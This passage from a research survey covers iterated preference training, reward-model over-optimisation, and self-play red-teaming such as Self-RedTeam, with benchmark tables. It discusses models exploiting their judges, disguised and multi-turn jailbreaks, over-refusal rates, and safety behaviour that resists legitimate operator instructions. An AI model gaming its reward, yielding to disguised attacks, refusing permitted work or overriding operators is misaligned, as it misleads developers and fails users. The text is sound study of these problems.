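With this loss, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2 per cent, with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8 per cent with the same prompts and judge, and its answers averaged 2,066 characters. Stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length. All of these tests were chat benchmarks, so they don't show whether the new loss improves transfer to other tasks.

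Growing length is one form of over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the quality of the model's answers stalls or falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tracked over-optimisation through four rounds of simulated training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and supplied the "gold" score. In each round, it labelled new answers from the current language model, which had 410 million parameters. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and the language model then trained with PPO to raise the smaller model's score. The smaller reward model was therefore updated each round on the kind of answers it would have to score.

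The outcome of repeated rounds depended on what Wolf and colleagues carried from one round to the next. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds with the better designs, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances, and the small judge's scores followed it more closely. Gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained under every design.

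| Carried between rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | All rounds, a sample from each, or the latest only | Keeping all rounds gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward models | The latest, or a combination of all rounds | Combining helped little with the smallest reward models, but combining the scores of larger ones nearly matched keeping all the labels |
| Language model | Restart from the initial model, continue from the latest, or blend the two kinds of start | Restarting was safest, blending improved steadily, and continuing often failed |

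The choice of which language model to start each round from matters most for iterative DPO, which usually continues from the latest version. In the simulation, models trained this way over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of randomness in the models' answers, so exploiting the judge and losing diversity may reinforce each other. Blending improved the average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

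These models were very small, and the penalty for departing from the starting model was weak. Because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, the experiment shows whether gains hold under a different judge, but not whether they carry over to other tasks.

*TPMM-DPO* compares results on familiar prompts with results on prompts from another dataset, and also varies the share of wrong labels. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with three rounds of DPO. A strong reward model labelled new answers, and the researchers reversed some of those labels at random. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training.

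| Test prompts and labels | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts, no labels reversed | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Familiar prompts, 10% reversed | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Prompts from another dataset, 10% reversed | 54.2 | 57.4 | 51.1 |

With no reversed labels, the third round still helped on familiar prompts. With a tenth of the labels reversed, the win rate on these prompts fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 prompts. The 6.3-point fall on the other dataset is less likely to be chance, and it erased most of the earlier gain. A developer who tested only familiar prompts could have missed it. Wrong labels are a plausible cause, but the number of rounds could also be responsible, because there was no run on the other dataset without reversed labels.

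The proposed remedy uses a weighted average of the models from all rounds as the reference, instead of only the latest model. When a tenth of the labels were reversed, this raised third-round win rates to 68.4 per cent on familiar prompts and 58.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Like blending in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, it pulls training back towards earlier versions of the model.

### Collapse under an automatic checker

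Training can also deteriorate when an automatic checker replaces the judge. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on Python programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model earned a reward only when its program passed the checker. Training ran for ten rounds of 20 steps, and each round started from the model the previous round produced.

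On average, the success rate within a round rose to a peak of 34 per cent and then fell to 17 per cent, with about four fifths of the fall in a single step. The final model solved 11.8 per cent of the test problems, compared with 25.0 per cent before training. The final model trained with GRPO did better, at 20.7 per cent, but its success rates also rose and fell within rounds. Using REINFORCE, Lin reached 22.2 per cent by stopping each round soon after the expected peak and passing the best version on to the next.

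Lin attributes the collapse to a loss of diversity and of general programming skill. Tests in C++, which the training did not include, cast doubt on the loss of general skill. After ten rounds of ordinary REINFORCE, four models averaged 9 per cent on Python problems but 21 per cent on C++. One of them solved 0.9 per cent in Python and 22.3 per cent in C++. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, but a model that had lost its programming skill would presumably have failed on both.

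High scores on the training task may also not carry over to other tasks. After three rounds, ordinary training averaged 45.6 per cent on Python and 17.8 per cent on C++. With a controller that could scale back or reject risky rounds, the averages were 32.1 and 24.3 per cent. Each average comes from three runs, so the C++ difference could be chance, but the method that scored higher on Python did not score higher on C++. The Python results also depend heavily on the test set. After five rounds of ordinary training, the average was 12.3 per cent on one set and 41.5 per cent on another.

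Self-labelled training can transfer well if the developer stops in time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model learned from maths problems by treating its own most common answer as correct. At its peak, this method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three held-out competition tests. With two of the three training sets, it worked about as well as training on the true answers. But longer training could make performance collapse, and a developer who relied only on the model's own labels might not notice.

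### The missing test of hard negatives

None of these studies varies the hardness of the negatives and then tests transfer. The closest evidence comes from out-of-distribution tests of Temporal Self-Rewarding, but that method changed the chosen answers as well as the negatives.

Indirect evidence suggests that transfer can be poor even without hard negatives. Accuracy on algebra fell under imitation, which has no negatives, and Lin's models collapsed without preference pairs. Close negatives may still add to the problem. To test this, a researcher could keep the chosen answers and labels fixed and vary the rejected answers while matching their lengths. A second judge would then score the models on other tasks, and the researcher would track how varied the models' answers are.

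### Broad transfer and later training

Two training methods can give similar scores on the trained task but transfer differently to other tasks. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached comparable accuracy in its training subject under GRPO and under self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When the training subject was a science, self-distillation lowered average accuracy in other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. When the model was trained on tool use, however, self-distillation raised accuracy elsewhere by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

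Alignment training can also transfer widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, using conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and caution for 5 per cent of the data. Each conversation was marked against its own criteria. The model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations than a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Scores declined significantly on three evaluations.

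When the special conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that improvement depended on what the training rewarded. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when they rewarded the desired traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness.

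The model also refused more often, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases in which neither model refused. The experiment shows that broad transfer is possible, but it did not use preference pairs or repeated rounds of self-generated data.

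To test whether the improvement would last, Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.36 for a model from before the reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial traits. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the scores fell by 0.35 and 0.31 respectively. The comparison model had not received the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on beneficial traits.

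Ordinary further training may do less damage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models' level of misalignment generally stayed the same after further training on harmless tasks. But Razin and colleagues found that further preference training on pairs of similar refusals can undo earlier progress, even though it never rewards harmful answers.

Persistence can be undesirable. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some trained safety decisions persisted despite legitimate instructions from the business operating the model, and that fine-tuning sometimes made them harder to override. None of these studies of persistence compares a model after one round of preference training with the same model after several, so they don't show whether extra rounds make alignment last longer.

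If later training weakens a behaviour, restoring it may be easier than teaching it the first time. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that have lost some of their safety behaviour recover it much faster when they are trained on alignment data again. A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts could therefore test its refusals afterwards and, if they have weakened, repeat a small part of the original safety training.

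## Whether training against a strengthening attacker protects against unseen attacks

Developers can only retest a model's refusals against known attacks, but real attackers can invent new ones. One response is to train an attacker model to write adversarial prompts while a defender model learns to resist them. Difficulty here means attack strength, which rises without a schedule as the two models improve together. Once the defender refuses a disguised request, such as the burglary play, the attacker gets no reward for it and has to find another disguise. The hope is that a defender trained this way will also resist attacks that the attacker never found.

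### Stronger attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first tried training against a strengthening attacker on image classifiers. Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image to increase the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with the correct label. The algorithm works in small steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. More steps generally make a stronger attack, so the number of steps provides a simple measure of strength, which attacks on language models lack.

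In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) added one step to the attack at each level of training, moving to the next level whenever accuracy stopped improving. The classifier became vulnerable again to weaker attacks. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy against six-step attacks was almost 100 per cent after the seventh level but fell below 10 per cent during the ninth.

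Mixing weaker attacks into every batch reduced the forgetting but left a worse problem, the classifier's weakness against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it classified 73 per cent of images correctly under every attack of up to seven steps, the strongest it had trained on. In a wider test that included attacks of up to 100 steps and other attack algorithms, it classified 3 per cent correctly. A classifier trained without a curriculum, against full-strength attacks from the start, classified 45 per cent correctly in the wider test.

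Cai and colleagues raised the 3 per cent to 66 by also rounding the pixel values coarsely before classification, a defence that other researchers had easily broken when it was used alone. But in a later test on a different network, the curriculum method scored 46.1 per cent against a 20-step attack, only slightly more than the 45.8 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. The curriculum also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 87.3 to 77.4 per cent.

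Even ordinary adversarial training generates new attacks against the current classifier at every step, so the attacks adapt as the classifier changes. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not prevent overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2 per cent and then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of training, while the error rate on attacked training images kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet, the error rate on attacked test images rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent.

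Keeping the best version from earlier in training matched the gains reported for newer methods, and 1,000 held-out images were enough to identify that version. Rice and colleagues found only one other remedy that did clearly better, which was to add a large set of extra images and still stop early. This cut a smaller network's error from 46.7 to 40.2 per cent. Training against an attacker that adapts therefore does not replace the need for varied training data.

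Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed training on the mildest attacks that succeed. Their "friendly" adversarial training stops altering an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong, or a few steps later. They argue that the strongest attacks push images of one class so far into another class's region that the classifier cannot fit both. As the classifier improves, fooling it takes more steps, so the attacks get stronger automatically, much as prompts get harder when developers match them to a model's ability.

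The friendly method of Zhang and colleagues scored 46.1 per cent against the 20-step attack, about the same as ordinary adversarial training. On unaltered images it scored 89.3 per cent, compared with 87.3 for ordinary adversarial training, so the milder attacks mainly reduced the loss of accuracy on those images. When Zhang and colleagues also allowed larger pixel changes in training, the method scored 49.9 per cent against the attack and 87.0 per cent on unaltered images. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that both the curriculum and friendly methods adjust attack strength by rules of thumb, without a quantitative criterion.

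The unseen attacks in these experiments are mostly better searches within the same limit on pixel changes as the training attacks. Prompts have no such limit, so a language model may face attacks of an entirely different kind from those it was trained against.

### One model in both roles

The fullest test with language models is Self-RedTeam, introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026). A single model plays both attacker and defender. It is updated by reinforcement learning after every batch, rather than trained on preference pairs in rounds, so the attacks never lag far behind the defence.

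Training starts from 26,000 plain requests in WildJailbreak, a publicly available safety dataset. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The model, as attacker, rewrites half of each kind to be more deceptive and leaves the rest unchanged. As defender, it then answers all of them. It reasons before each message, and neither role sees the other's reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.

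The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender is rewarded for giving harmless responses, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and is penalised for doing the opposite. The attacker can win by provoking a refusal of a harmless request, so a defender that refuses everything is penalised. Two smaller rewards fall outside the zero-sum game. One keeps both roles to the required format, and the other encourages the attacker to preserve the intent of the original request, so that harmless prompts stay harmless.

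Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but the defender's training can affect the attacker. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write an attack in about 25 per cent of cases, while the Qwen2.5 models almost never refused.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Let $x$ be the attacker's prompt, $y$ the defender's response and $r(x,y)$ a reward of −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ then compete over

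$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt.

To prove this, suppose that some prompt drew an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the reward to −1, so the equilibrium reward would have to be −1. But the defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0, which contradicts the assumption that the defender could not improve on its equilibrium reward.

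The theorem assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee this. It also counts a response as safe if the reward model scores it as safe, and assumes the attacker can send any prompt, whereas a trained attacker writes only the kinds of prompt it has learned to write.

The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, while a language model samples its responses. For such a model, the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is not negative. Suppose that a safe, helpful answer earns 1, a harmful one earns −1, and the attacker can already hold the reward to 0 with other prompts. A defender that answers some unused prompt harmfully four times in ten still averages 0.2 on it, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt and the defender has no reason to improve its responses. The guarantee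 is therefore weakest for prompts that the attacker does not send.

Harmless prompts cause another difficulty, because the theorem's proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. Liu and colleagues fit the extra rewards into the theory by treating them as limits on which strategies each side may use, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that the theorem then applies unchanged, but the rule forbids the strategy used in the proof. The proof would instead need a permitted strategy that responds safely to every harmful prompt and still answers every harmless one, which means assuming that the defender can tell the two apart.

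### Results on unfamiliar prompts

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. To preserve conversational quality, they also trained versions of both defenders with 30,000 supervised examples of the initial model answering ordinary harmless requests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, which the training did not use.

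| Qwen2.5-14B | Attack success rate (%) | Disguised harmless prompts answered (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts, with supervised data | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with supervised data | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play led to roughly half the attack success rate of training on fixed prompts, but both methods greatly reduced the model's chat performance. Adding supervised data restored this performance but raised the attack success rate against the self-play defender by ten points. Liu and colleagues count the version with supervised data as their full method, so the fairest comparison is 37.2 per cent for self-play against 50.5 per cent for fixed prompts.

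The defender trained on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training, and it refused more accurately there than the self-play defender, whose prompts kept changing. But it generally did worse on new benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the wrong defender. Training scores had been misleading in the same way for the image classifiers that withstood seven-step attacks but failed against longer ones.

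However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of a strengthening attacker. According to the paper, the fixed set contained only the plain requests, while the self-play defender also trained on disguised ones. Some of the defender's advantage on disguised test prompts may come from having seen disguises before. A fairer control would train on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, of which WildJailbreak has many.

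WildJailbreak supplied both the original training requests and the test prompts, so the defender may have already seen the subjects even though the disguises were new. The next table compares the two defenders on four benchmarks, with supervised data in every case. The last model is a version of Llama from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse.

| Attack success rate, fixed prompts / self-play (%) | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
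|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 30.0 / 24.5 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 20.2 / 17.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 12.2 / 8.0 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 10.2 / 9.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2 / 24.0 | 25.1 / 13.8 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 45.2 / 39.6 |

Self-play did better with all five models on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Results on HarmBench were mixed. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks shared online, self-play had no advantage except with the Llama model that had lost its refusals. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since that Llama model's WildJailbreak score varied by about 8 points between checkpoints. But the pattern suggests the benefit is greatest on prompts from the same source as the training data and may disappear on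 others.

Self-play without supervised data did lower attack success on DAN for the Qwen models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.0 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for the defender trained on fixed prompts. Preserving chat quality may therefore be part of the reason the table shows no gain.

Liu and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam against three automated methods that adapt their prompts to the model under attack, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. For Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rates of two of these methods, PAIR from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent and AutoDAN from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. The attacks were scored by judges other than WildGuard, the training judge, so it is unlikely that the defender had only learned to satisfy WildGuard. But these tests compare Self-RedTeam only with the model before training, so they show that the training helped but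 not whether it needed a strengthening attacker.

The third method, X-Teaming, is the clearest case of an unfamiliar kind of attack, because it spreads its attack over several messages while the attacker in Self-RedTeam sends only one. The defence was weak against it. Its success rate fell from 88 to 62 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, from 88 to 80 for the 7-billion one and from 76 to 66 for the 14-billion one. The test had 50 harmful requests, so the drops for the two larger models amount to four and five requests. A model that refuses the burglary play in a single message could still give the same help over several.

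### Strength and variety of attacks

In self-play, the attacks became more varied as well as better matched to the defender. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. With the fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 29.8 per cent.

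The entropy $H$ of the distribution over tactics, in bits, measures their spread. The quantity $2^H$ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. It was 1.9 for the lone attacker and 4.6 in self-play. An attacker facing a fixed defender can repeat whatever works, but repetition soon stops working against a defender that learns.

Self-play can instead narrow the range of attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (June 2026) introduced AdvGRPO and found that training attacker and defender together tended to have this effect, which they suggest may explain why the defender was weak against unfamiliar attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (July 2026) reported that their attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against one defender, and that training against many defenders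 kept the range wide.

An attacker can therefore lose variety, as a model does in ordinary preference rounds, even while its opponent keeps improving. This makes it hard to say why Self-RedTeam's defender does better than one trained on fixed prompts. The attacks may have helped because they were hard for the defender at that point in training, because they were varied, or simply because they were disguised. The measurements of variety are not enough to separate these explanations, since nobody trained a defender on the lone attacker's repetitive output.

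A researcher could separate these causes by saving every attack from a self-play run and training a new defender on them in random order. If the new defender did as well as the original, the benefit would come from the content of the attacks rather than from their keeping pace with the defender. Training more defenders on subsets with equal success rates but different numbers of tactics would then show how much variety contributes. Results from image classifiers give some reason to expect that variety matters more, since raising attack strength in steps added little there, while extra images clearly helped.

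### The cost in refused requests

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. They measured over-refusal as well as attack success. One of their tests, XSTest, has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Attack success, DAN (%) | Harmless requests answered, XSTest (%) |
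|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 67.5 | 54.0 | 92.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, latent adversarial training | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 21.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 86.4 | 39.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training | 22.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 48.4 | 21.7 | 96.4 |

Judged by attack success alone, latent adversarial training is much the better defence. But the Llama model answered only one of the 250 harmless requests (0.4 per cent), and the Qwen model answered little more than half. The same Llama model did answer 82.4 per cent of the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, so the 0.4 per cent figure may exaggerate how often it would refuse in general use.

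Self-play can also produce over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 2.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but the model answered only 52.8 per cent of the disguised harmless prompts. With the full method, it answered 93.6 per cent of them, and attacks succeeded 21.4 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues consider the harmless prompts in training essential for preventing blanket refusal. This is plausible, but they did not train a version without those prompts.

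Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam slightly increased the share of XSTest requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered, but figures that Bullwinkel and colleagues take from a different group show a fall from 95.6 to 82.8 per cent. The two groups may have tested different versions of the trained model. If the lower figure is right, the harmless prompts limited over-refusal but did not prevent it, and the model now refuses about one in eight of the requests it used to answer.
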